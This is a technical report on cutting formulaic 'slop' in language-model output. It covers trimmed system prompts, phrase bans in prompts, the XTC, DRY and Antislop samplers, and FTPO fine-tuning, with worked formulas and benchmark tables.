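In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed most of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding assistant. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, reports a cut of over 80% for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

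One deleted rule limited comments, the notes programmers leave in code for other people. Anthropic had told Claude to write none by default and never more than one short line. It now tells Claude to write code like the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". The old rule prevented many bad comments by earlier models but was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation. It could also clash with other instructions. Anthropic found requests that included an instruction to document code as appropriate and another, from a different source, not to add comments.

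In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar said the team now writes fewer "do not do this" instructions because Claude reacts to them very strongly, and they cause confusion when they contradict a later request. His colleague Cat Wu had found rules in the prompt that were right about 90% of the time. Because the model receives these rules every time, it also applies them in the other 10% of cases, where they are wrong.

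According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar described the cut as a reversal. He said early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, prompts grew longer as models understood them better, and now they are shrinking again. He also said examples limit the newest models, which are more imaginative than the examples Anthropic gave them. Anthropic's general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone.

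The figure broadly matches an outside check in *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a Product Compass newsletter article. The article reports that the prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and to 514 with it off (an 81% cut). Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full prompt of 2,094 words. Wu confirmed that only the most advanced models get the short version.

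The cut shows that strong models can do without many rules, at least for coding. Anthropic reported only that coding results were no worse, which doesn't show that models write better prose with fewer rules. Wu also told Willison that the team isn't completely confident that a given change to the prompt improves the output. Anthropic added rules on wording to Claude's chat prompt three months later.

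### When a model is too literal

A model that follows instructions closely can apply a style rule where it does harm. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* warns that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when a change of course would be better. *Prompting best practices* gives a similar warning about bullets. Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so the sample prompt against markdown can suppress structure that the content needs. Anthropic tells developers to remove the prompt for that model or use a shorter rule.

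The instruction "Be brief" can go wrong because it doesn't specify whether to leave out minor points or squeeze them all into fragments. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to leave out minor points and to avoid fragments, abbreviations and chains of arrows. Anthropic claims that one short instruction like this works as well as listing each unwanted pattern.

A ban on a word can also cover too little if it is taken literally. A model could obey a ban on "delve" and still write "delving". In *Don't Say It!* (2026), an experiment based on the party game Taboo, the researchers told the models to avoid every word with the same root as a forbidden one.

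Wu advises imagining how a well-meaning person might misread an instruction, then softening it until it is always accurate. "Never use lists" might become "Use paragraphs unless the reader has to follow steps in order." But applying each exception requires judgement, and a weaker model may treat a few separate facts as steps. A developer whose product uses both large and small models may therefore need a different prompt for each, as Anthropic does for Claude Code.

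## Banning phrases while the text is generated

Developers can suppress a word during generation without retraining the model or relying on it to follow a style instruction. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that picks the token can lower some of those probabilities first. This can make a word such as "tapestry" almost impossible to produce.

### Why banning single tokens fails

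The simplest ban lowers a token's logit so far that the software never picks it. Paech and colleagues tested this method by lowering the logit by 100, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Many words are hard to block because they consist of several tokens. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. Blocking "atonic" comes too late, because the model has already written "cat" and has to finish the word some other way.

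Banning tokens does more damage when the target is a phrase rather than a single word. To block "voice barely above a whisper" by its first token, the software has to block "voice" everywhere. With thousands of phrases on the banlist, the model loses much of its ordinary vocabulary. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way in gemma-3-12b, its writing score from a GPT-5 judge fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. Typical faults were repetition, misspellings and incoherence. The researchers consider token banning unusable at 2,000 patterns or more.

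Penalizing a token, a milder measure than banning it, also makes other words that contain it less likely. *Slider Settings*, a help page for the story-writing service NovelAI, warns that the service's repetition penalty makes "interchange" less likely after the model has used "intercom", because both words begin with the token "inter".

### What XTC and DRY do

In 2024, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, an independent researcher, proposed two samplers that are now common in software for running open models. A sampler is the part of the software that selects the next token. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") makes a model's choices less predictable, and DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") stops it from repeating itself.

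XTC looks for tokens with a probability above a threshold, often 10%. If there are at least two, it removes all of them except the least likely. A second setting controls how often it does this. In the tomato example from the first section, "Great" had a probability of 67%, "Leave" 24% and "Yes" 9%. XTC would remove "Great", which would raise the chance of "Leave" to 73%.

That would remove the formulaic opener, but only because it happened to be the most likely token. If "Leave" had a probability of 67% and "Great" 24%, XTC would remove "Leave" and make "Great" the most likely start. XTC uses only the probabilities at one position, so it can't identify words the model overuses. It also does nothing when one token dominates, as "whisper" might after "voice barely above a".

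XTC makes writing more varied. In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) had 150 paid raters compare stories that Gemma 3 27B wrote with and without the sampler. The raters found the XTC version more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version more creative in 21%. In a separate test, answers to the same prompt resembled each other less with XTC. So XTC can indirectly weaken a shared habit, but developers can't use it to target a particular one.

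DRY penalises a token if it would continue a passage that already appears in the conversation. If the model has written "Keep the tomatoes on the counter" and later writes "Keep the tomatoes on the", DRY makes "counter" less likely. It subtracts this amount from the token's logit:

$$\lambda \, \beta^{\,n-L}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the match so far, and $L$ is the length at which the penalty starts. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the default settings as $\lambda$ = 0.8, $\beta$ = 1.75 and $L$ = 2. With these settings, the penalty is 0.8 points for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 23 for eight.

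Weidmann, Roush and colleagues tested DRY on three small models in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). It cut the share of generation steps that extended a repeated passage of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. They found no loss of accuracy on a set of school maths problems with Llama-3-70B, but Chen and Wang, who used smaller models, found that DRY lowered accuracy on maths tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Solving a maths problem often requires repeating an expression exactly, which DRY discourages.

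DRY penalises repetition only within a single conversation. A model that opens every chat with "Great question!" may use the phrase only once in each, so DRY doesn't penalise it. Slop is repeated across many separate answers, so a sampler can suppress it only if someone supplies a list of phrases to target.

### How the Antislop sampler works

Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler takes such a list, compiled by the counting method described earlier. It is a backtracking sampler, meaning that it lets the model finish a banned phrase, then returns to where the phrase began and tries another continuation. It works in five steps:

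1. **Detect.** The program stores the text so far and the probabilities at each position. As the model writes, the program searches the text for anything on the banlist.
2. **Backtrack.** When it finds a match, it deletes the text from the first token of the phrase onwards.
3. **Reduce.** It lowers the probability of that first token at that position.
4. **Filter.** It discards unlikely tokens, so that the replacement makes sense.
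5. **Resample.** It draws a token from those that remain, and the model continues from there.

The reduction depends on a setting called ban strength, $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At $s$ = 0, the probability doesn't change. It falls to a hundredth of its original value at 0.2, a ten-thousandth at 0.4, and a ten-billionth at 1, which in practice is a complete ban.

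The filter in step 4 is called min-p. According to the documentation of llm-samplers, a software library that includes a similar anti-slop method, min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 60%, min-p removes every token below 6%. If the most likely token has only 5%, the cutoff falls to 0.5%. The filter is therefore strict when one token is very likely and lenient when there are many reasonable options.

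The program acts only after the whole phrase has appeared, so banning "catatonic", which the model writes as "cat" followed by "atonic", doesn't stop the model from writing about cats. At the position where the program backtracks, other words that begin with "cat" also become less likely, but only there. The program also matches whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't apply to "cation".

If the program draws the same token again in step 5, it lets the phrase stand and ignores that match from then on. Without this rule, it could go back to the same place forever. The rule also allows a banned phrase to stay in the text at lower strengths, which Paech and colleagues call soft banning.

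### When a banned word is the right word

Soft banning is meant for cases where a banned word is the only sensible one. In Paech and colleagues' example, "tapestry" is on the banlist and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99. The next most likely token, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The example uses a ban strength of 0.2 and a min-p of 0.1.

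The program backtracks and lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10⁻², or 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". Min-p removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so "Mural" drops out. "Tapestry" is the only token left, so the program draws it again and the essay keeps its subject.

The table extends the example to other strengths, using the same formula and leaving out any tokens besides these two.

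| Ban strength | "Tapestry" after the reduction | "Mural" | Chance that "Tapestry" stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 0.0005 | 17% |
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 | 0% |

At a strength of 0.4, "Mural" is about five times as likely as "Tapestry", so the essay would probably begin, wrongly, with "The art of Mural". The result also depends on the min-p setting. Paech and colleagues' published pipeline settings use 0.01 instead of 0.1. At 0.01, "Mural" would pass the filter even at a strength of 0.2, and the software would draw it about 5% of the time.

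Paech and colleagues also tested whether a model could still use a banned phrase when a user required it, by prompting for a 500-word story that included the phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary writing but fully allowed them in these stories.

This may be consistent with the "Mural" case, because a prompt that dictates the exact words probably makes the next word much more predictable. At a strength of 0.4 and a min-p of 0.1, a word with a probability of 0.99 is certain to be kept only if every alternative has a probability below about 0.00001. A request for an essay on tapestry doesn't dictate the first noun, so alternatives may stay above that limit.

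No single setting in the test achieved both full suppression and full compliance with users' requests for listed phrases. A strength of 1 bans everything on the list, including phrases the user has asked for. At 0.4, the model can comply with such requests, but about a tenth of the slop remains.

Soft banning also relies on the assumption that a very high probability means the word is needed, but a strong habit can produce the same probability. After writing "a rich" in an essay about London, a model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "history" 0.0005 purely out of habit. The formula would treat this like the essay on weaving, so at a strength of 0.2 the cliché would stay. Soft bans therefore work least well on the strongest habits, as Rana found for bans written into prompts.

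### Catching "not X, but Y"

To ban "not X, but Y" sentences, the sampler uses regular expressions, the search patterns described earlier. Paech and colleagues print five for this construction. One of them looks for these parts in order:

- a contraction such as "isn't", or "not" followed by "just", "only", "merely" or "because"
- up to 100 characters without a full stop or similar mark
- a full stop, semicolon or similar mark
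- "it", "they" or "you", with or without an ending such as "'s"
- a word of at least four letters, apart from some exceptions such as "still" and "already"

In the sentence "Storing tomatoes isn't just about freshness; it's about flavour," the banned pattern begins at "isn't" and is complete once the model has written the second "about". The program then goes back to the token where "isn't" began and draws again. If the next draw is "affects", the sentence might become "Storing tomatoes affects their flavour."

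In a test on qwen3-4b, a small open model that overused the construction, these bans reduced the construction's rate to zero. This is a much firmer result for sentence patterns than any prompt in the previous section achieved. But the zero covers only the versions that the banned patterns describe, which don't seem to include the comma version in the tomato answer.

The patterns also match sentences that aren't slop, such as "The fridge isn't broken; it's unplugged", which corrects a real misunderstanding. The sampler would make the model rephrase it, perhaps as "The fridge is unplugged". That is usually harmless, but an answer that explains why a common belief is wrong may need several such contrasts.

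### What the tests measured

The main test compared methods on gemma-3-12b, with banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and 1,000 pieces of creative writing for each condition. The Antislop sampler removed every listed pattern and had a slightly higher writing score than the unmodified model. A smaller test with 96 prompts from another source gave similar results.

The score came from GPT-5, which rated spelling and grammar, formatting errors, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Most of these categories cover faults that appear when a method damages a model. The score is therefore good evidence that backtracking, unlike token banning, doesn't break the text, but weaker evidence that readers would like the text better.

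Paech and colleagues used no human raters in their quality tests, and they ask other researchers to repeat the tests with people. Human ratings matter here because GPT-5 missed nearly everything that Shaib and colleagues' editors had marked as faulty. The XTC study did use human raters, but they judged a different sampler.

The evidence is also narrow because the tests of the sampler used creative writing, where swapping one word for another rarely makes a sentence false. In a medical or legal answer, the second most likely word might change the meaning, as "Mural" did. Although Paech and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, independent tests of the sampler are still lacking. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the 2026 papers on XTC and DRY.

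### The cost in speed

Every time the sampler backtracks, it discards text the model has already produced, which slows generation. Throughput, the amount of text a server produces in a given time, fell by 69% with a banlist of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with one of 8,000.

Paech and colleagues describe these figures as worst cases, because most users don't need such long lists. Part of the loss comes from their program requesting text from the server in chunks, 20 tokens at a time in the published settings, and checking each chunk only when it is complete. If a banned word ends at the third token, the server still generates 17 more, which the program discards. Building the sampler into the server software would avoid this waste, but the sampler would still have to backtrack.

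Readers may also notice a delay. Most assistants show their answers word by word, and a program can't take back a phrase the user has already read. KoboldCpp, a program for running models on a personal computer, therefore holds back enough text to cover the longest phrase on its list of banned phrases. A five-word phrase causes a barely noticeable delay, but a search pattern that spans 120 characters would require holding back about 20 words.

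### What replaces a banned phrase

After a ban, the sampler picks from the model's remaining choices, which can turn a minor habit into a major one. Suppose a model names the heroine of a story "Elara" 60% of the time, "Freya" 20%, and "Nadia" and "Isolde" 10% each. If a developer bans "Elara", the other probabilities grow in proportion, and "Freya" rises to 50%, often enough that readers would soon tire of it too.

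Banned words can also return in a slightly different form. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research on machine translation, in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related words. Whole-word matching makes this easier, since a ban on "tapestry" doesn't cover "tapestries". In the paper's own word lists, the three most widespread entries across 67 models are "flickered", "flicker" and "flickering". The banlist needs all three, and it would still allow "glimmered".

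Bans on phrases are somewhat harder to evade. The program skips small words, so one entry can cover "heart hammered against his ribs" and "heart hammered against her ribs", but not "pulse hammered against his ribs".

The software can also ban the phrases a model substitutes for banned ones. In the first round, it collects ordinary answers and builds the banlist. In the second, it has the model write with the bans in place, counts again and can add any phrases the model now overuses. Further rounds can catch phrases that emerge later. A comment in the settings file claims that two rounds are enough to find most slop.

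However, the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns after the first ban. This keeps the list at exactly 2,000, which is useful for comparing methods, but it also means the second count doesn't change what is banned. The 100% suppression figure covers only patterns on the list, so it would still be 100% if "Freya" had replaced "Elara" in half the stories.

A developer could measure substitution by making a new slop profile of text written under the ban and comparing its highest ratios with the old ones. If the substitutes appear only three times as often as in human writing, while the banned phrases appeared a thousand times as often, the ban has still helped. Paech and colleagues don't report this comparison for the sampler.

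### Who can use phrase bans

A backtracking sampler must receive the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position and send back a shortened answer for the model to continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do both.

Paech and colleagues provide one version for Transformers, a popular software library, and another for servers with a "completions" endpoint, where a program sends any text and the model continues it. Heiervang Technologies' *vLLM*, a reference page on a widely used server program, lists this endpoint as still available alongside the newer one for chats. With the published settings, the program requests the 20 most likely tokens at each position and keeps these lists, so it can choose a replacement without sending the server another request.

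Working from outside the server is slower but requires less control over it. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a developer who wants to change the logits inside vLLM with custom code has to load that code when the server starts. A customer who rents access to someone else's server usually can't do that.

Several programs for personal computers have phrase bans built in. KoboldCpp added one in October 2024, in a release nicknamed the "shivers down your spine edition", and initially limited it to 48 phrases. ExLlama, another program for running open models, can only block listed phrases completely, not just make them less likely. Sukino, who shares settings for the chat program SillyTavern, publishes a ready-made banlist for KoboldCpp, TabbyAPI and other software based on ExLlama.

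Sukino warns that online APIs and other programs can ban only single tokens, so using the list with them "will break the model". NovelAI, a hosted service, has a penalty for repeated phrases. According to *Advanced*, NovelAI's help page on that setting, the first token of a recurring sentence isn't penalized, and each later one receives a stronger penalty. Like DRY, the penalty acts on repetition within one story and doesn't take a list of clichés.

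A business that builds on a closed model will therefore usually have to rely on prompts, or check finished answers and request new ones. The companies that own these models could use backtracking themselves, but Anthropic bans "genuinely" in a prompt, which suggests that it doesn't use a sampler for this purpose or that the sampler isn't enough. A plausible reason to avoid backtracking is that it slows generation, so a company that serves millions of users would need more hardware to produce the same number of answers.

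### Why layout is harder to ban

Bullets are easy to detect but hard to replace, because the model has usually already introduced a list by the time the first bullet appears.

In the formulaic tomato answer, the line before the first bullet is "Here are the key things to consider:". Suppose the model then gives a hyphen a probability of 90%, the numeral "1." 5%, a bold label 3% and the word "They" 0.1%. Banning the hyphen completely makes "1." the most likely token. With min-p set to 0.1, every token below 0.5% is then removed, including "They". Only a numbered list or a series of bold labels is left, so the ban replaces one formulaic layout with another.

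The developer could also ban numbered lists and bold labels, but the text would still contain a sentence introducing a list. A better pattern would begin its match at "Here are", so that the program would go back to the point before that introduction. The server would then discard a whole sentence each time, and the model might write a similar one on its next attempt. None of the studies of these samplers tests a ban on bullets.

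Layout characters also have many uses. An asterisk can mark a bullet, bold text or multiplication, and a hyphen at the start of a line can be a minus sign or part of a program. DRY therefore exempts line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks by default. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the exemption, DRY wrongly penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often. XTC can also protect line breaks.

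The exemptions can also weaken DRY's penalty in structured text, where Chen and Wang found that models are most likely to get stuck in a loop. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of answers to prompts that called for structure and in none of its answers to prose prompts. DRY's matches can't cross an exempt character, so the penalty stays small when a loop consists of short lines, and the loop may never end.

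Chen and Wang's solution counts how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, including layout characters. Adding this count to DRY reduced loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 structured answers. Requiring such a long match leaves ordinary lists alone, since their items differ. The method is therefore safe to use on layout, but for the same reason it can't prevent needless bullets.

The last obstacle is that some lists are useful. Soft banning can't distinguish them from needless ones, because the model may assign a bullet a 99% probability both in a recipe and in an answer to a question about tomatoes. Banning only needless lists would require judging what the reader needs, which a banlist can't do.

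### After the ban is lifted

The bans don't change the model's weights, so the old phrases return as soon as the developer turns the sampler off or moves the model to software that lacks it. A system prompt's effect is just as temporary, but the sampler is far more dependable while it is running.

When a word is banned, another always takes its place. Whether the substitute becomes overused too depends on how the remaining probabilities are spread. If a heroine's usual name is banned, a model with dozens of plausible alternatives will vary its choice, while a model with one strong second choice will mostly use that. Developers can find newly overused words by repeating the counts and add them to the list, but a longer list slows the model down.

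The sampler does not change the training reward, so the next version of the model will probably overuse the same words. However, the sampler can produce training data for changing the weights. Each time it backtracks, it records the token that began the banned phrase and the available alternatives, which is the kind of example FTPO trains on.

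## Fine-tuning a model to stop using particular phrases

A phrase ban works only while the sampler is running, and in Paech and colleagues' tests it cut a server's throughput by more than two-thirds. Fine-tuning can build the ban into the model's weights, so the extra computation happens once, during training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. However, it is hard to remove a few favourite phrases without damaging the rest of the model's writing.

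### Why it is risky to train away a favourite

Suppose a model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and gives "Elara" an 80% probability of being the next token. To bring that below 3%, training has to lower the token's logit by about 5 relative to the alternatives, which divides its odds by about 150.

That is a large change. The same weights produce the logits for every token in every context, so an adjustment big enough to remove "Elara" can also change words in unrelated sentences. Paech and colleagues warn that shifts of this size can easily make a model write worse or collapse into repetition.

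### Unlikelihood training

An early method of training against unwanted text came from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. They wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token $x_t$ that comes next in a human text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each token $c$ in a set $C$ of unwanted ones:

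$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \ln\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the model to reduce this total, called the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\alpha$ is 1, an unwanted "Elara" adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 80%, but only 0.11 if the probability is 10%.

In the first stage, the unwanted tokens were those that had already occurred in the text. In the second, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalized any sequence it repeated. When the software always picked the most likely token, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The second stage took only 1,500 updates. The model became slightly worse at predicting human text, but crowd workers preferred its continuations to those of the ordinary model 82% of the time.

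Welleck and colleagues also showed that, with $\alpha$ at 1, once the unwanted token has a probability above 50%, each update makes every other token more likely, whether or not it makes sense in the sentence. The least likely tokens rise the least, but there can be tens of thousands of them. Phrases that a model overuses are often in this range, so the side effect would be largest where a developer most needs the method.

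### How sampler records become training examples

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues developed for slop, specifies which tokens may replace the unwanted one and holds the rest of the vocabulary nearly still. Each training example has three parts:

1. the prompt and the model's answer up to the point where a banned phrase began, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
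2. one rejected token, "Elara"
3. several accepted tokens, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The backtracking sampler supplies the training examples, so nobody has to write or rate any text. In each example, the rejected token is the one that began the banned phrase, and the accepted tokens are the alternatives that remained after the sampler filtered out unlikely ones. An example meant to discourage "voice barely above a whisper" would reject "voice" only where the model was about to write that phrase, so the model could still use "voice" elsewhere.

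The raw records are uneven because a model that constantly writes "Elara" produces many examples of it. The published settings remove many examples of the most common rejected tokens and some examples of the most common accepted ones. They also discard any example with fewer than four accepted tokens, which probably filters out most cases where the banned word was the only sensible choice, such as "tapestry" in an essay on tapestry weaving. At most 12,000 examples remain for training.

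### Rewarding the alternatives up to a margin

FTPO's loss has three terms. The first, the preference loss, pushes each accepted token ahead of the rejected one. If $y$ stands for a token's logit, the lead of accepted token $c$ over rejected token $r$ is $\Delta_c = y_c - y_r$. The loss is a weighted average over the accepted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

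The margin $m$ is the target lead of an accepted token over the rejected one. Its default value is 2, at which the accepted token is about 7.4 times as likely. The weight $w_c$ equals $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so it is 1 while the accepted token is behind or level and falls to 0 by the time the token reaches the margin.

The table shows an invented example in which "Elara" falls by 4 points during training and each accepted name rises by 1. The probabilities exclude all other tokens.

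| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit later | Probability later | Lead later | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara (rejected) | 6 | 80% | 2 | 3% | – | – |
| Freya | 4 | 11% | 5 | 52% | 3 | 0 |
| Nadia | 3 | 4% | 4 | 19% | 2 | 0 |
| Isolde | 3 | 4% | 4 | 19% | 2 | 0 |
| Madelyne | 2 | 1% | 3 | 7% | 1 | 0.5 |

Before training, the accepted names trail "Elara" by 2, 3, 3 and 4 points, so each has a weight of 1. Their terms are 4.02, 5.01, 5.01 and 6.00, so the loss is the average, 5.01. Later, only "Madelyne" is short of the margin. It has a weight of 0.5 and a term of 1.31, so the loss is (0.5 × 1.31)/0.5, or 1.31.

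If "Madelyne" gains one more point, all the weights become zero, and so does the preference loss. The weights are necessary because the logarithm never reaches zero and is still 0.69 at the margin. Without them, training would keep lowering the score of "Elara" and raising the scores of the other names.

### Holding the other logits in place

The other two terms penalise the model for moving away from its original logits, $y^{\text{old}}$. One applies to the set $T$ of accepted and rejected tokens, and the other to the set $N$ of all remaining tokens:

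$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{old}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

The tokens in $T$ have to move for the training to work, so the first $\tau$ points of movement are free. The published settings put $\tau$ at 0.5. They also multiply the penalty on $T$ by only 0.05 and the one on $N$ by 0.4:

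$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

In the example, "Elara" has moved 3.5 points beyond the free zone, and each of the four accepted names has moved 0.5 points beyond it. The squares of these five distances average 2.65, which adds 0.13 to the loss. If every other token had moved by 0.3 points, the penalty on $N$ would add another 0.04. The total loss would then be 1.48, down from 5.01 at the start.

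Both penalties use logits instead of probabilities because a token's probability also depends on the logits of other tokens. In the example, a token outside the table would become about 1.8 times as likely even if its logit stayed the same, because "Elara" no longer takes up most of the probability. A penalty on changes in probability would push that token's logit down to compensate.

To limit the damage further, Paech and colleagues trained only the model's last five layers and its output layer in their main tests, and stopped training once the accepted tokens scored higher than the rejected one in 85% of the examples.

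### FTPO compared with DPO

DPO can train on the same examples, using one accepted token at a time. Paech and colleagues compared the two methods on gemma-3-12b with banlists of three lengths. A GPT-5 judge scored writing quality out of 100. Lexical diversity combines several measures of vocabulary variety, with the original model set to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens for the long-form score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

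| Version | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | Long-form writing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 | 47.5 | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 | 49.4 | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 | 52.3 | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 | 36.6 | 54.1% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 | 34.8 | 54.9% |
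| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 | 26.9 | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more of the listed patterns than DPO at every banlist length and did far less damage to the writing. DPO did more damage as the banlist grew, eventually cutting the model's lexical diversity by about a quarter and its long-form score by nearly half.

The formula for DPO helps to explain the difference. For a pair of single tokens, the loss is

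$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta - \Delta^{\text{old}})}\right)$$

where $\Delta^{\text{old}}$ is the accepted token's lead before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used for the table, moving "Freya" from 2 points behind "Elara" to 3 points ahead lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.47. The push on the two logits is still about three-quarters as strong as at the start, whereas FTPO would already have stopped pushing "Freya". The DPO formula also depends only on the gap between the two tokens, so training can satisfy it by lowering both, provided that the rejected one falls further.

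A higher $\beta$ makes DPO change the model less. When Paech and colleagues raised it to 1.0 in a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% but removed only 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO removed 94.4%, also with little loss of quality. The table therefore shows DPO at a setting that was harmful for this task. At the better setting, FTPO still has a large advantage, removing about 20 percentage points more of the patterns at similar quality.

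FTPO training with the 2,000-pattern list lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 percentage points and the long-form score by 3.8 points. Neither score fell with the 8,000-pattern list, although a longer banlist should do more harm. The differences may be partly chance, or the 8,000-pattern training may have changed the model's use of each phrase less, since it also removed fewer of the banned phrases. If the cap of 12,000 examples applied to every list, the 8,000-pattern list had an average of 1.5 examples per pattern, compared with 6 for the 2,000-pattern list.

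### What happens without the safeguards

Paech and colleagues then trained gemma-3-12b with individual safeguards turned off or strengthened, this time aiming for the accepted tokens to win in 95% of examples. The last three columns show the average change in logits.

| Setting | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Rejected tokens | Accepted tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
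| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.93 | +1.23 | −0.26 |
| No effective margin cut-off | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.02 | +1.48 | −0.35 |
| No penalty on accepted and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.31 | −2.91 | −3.17 |
| That penalty eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.50 | +1.18 | +0.07 |

The collapsed model mentioned earlier came from a run in which the researchers effectively disabled the cut-off by raising the margin from 2 to 16. Training therefore kept pushing the accepted and rejected tokens apart after the accepted ones had passed the usual 2-point lead. By the end, the gap between them had widened by an average of 8.5 points, compared with 5.2 in the default run.

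Removing the penalty on accepted and rejected tokens caused a different failure, in which the scores of accepted tokens also fell, though less than those of rejected tokens. A much stronger penalty protected the quality of the writing but left almost half of the slop. FTPO's good results therefore depend on settings that suit the model.

Results differed on other models. On Mistral Small, FTPO removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns, and the quality score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition during training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This removed 66.4% of the patterns, and the quality score fell from 64.3 to 63.2. Llama was the largest of the three models, and the assistants most people use are probably larger still, so developers can't assume they would get the same result as with gemma-3-12b.

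Language models also assigned all of the quality scores. As with the sampler, the scores show that FTPO didn't break gemma-3-12b, but they don't show whether readers would enjoy its stories more.

The evidence covers only words and short phrases in fiction. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list turn off the search patterns for "not X, but Y", so the 92.4% doesn't include that construction. Bullets would be even harder to remove, because the most likely alternatives to a bullet's hyphen are often other list markers, in which case FTPO would teach the model to write numbered lists.

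### New favourites after training

In the example with "Elara", FTPO raised the probability of "Freya" from 11% to 52%. The accepted tokens are the model's own next choices, and nothing in the loss prevents one of them from becoming a new cliché. FTPO gives an extra push to names that are behind, such as "Madelyne", which evens out the probabilities a little, but the push stops once a name reaches the margin.

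*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) independently tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. It was one of 20 models that wrote stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each story based on the same five pictures or a list of what they showed. The names on its training banlist became rarer, but other names became more common. When the researchers also told this model not to use its 20 most frequent remaining names, it named 51 characters "Fitzwilliam".

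Banning a model's favourite phrases can still reduce repetition even if it develops new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name. This averaged about 7% without any countermeasure and 1.6% when the prompt banned the 20 most common names. Most of the remaining 1.6% came from new favourites, which were far less dominant than the old ones. The ban also made the names less natural. The share of English names that appear in a US register of real first names dropped from 52% to 20%. These figures are for bans in prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of what FTPO might do.

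Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted how often stories opened with the same four words. FTPO training halved the share of English stories that used the most common opening, while telling models to avoid clichés mostly left that share unchanged or raised it. The FTPO model's most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before. A developer would therefore need a separate banlist and training examples for each language.

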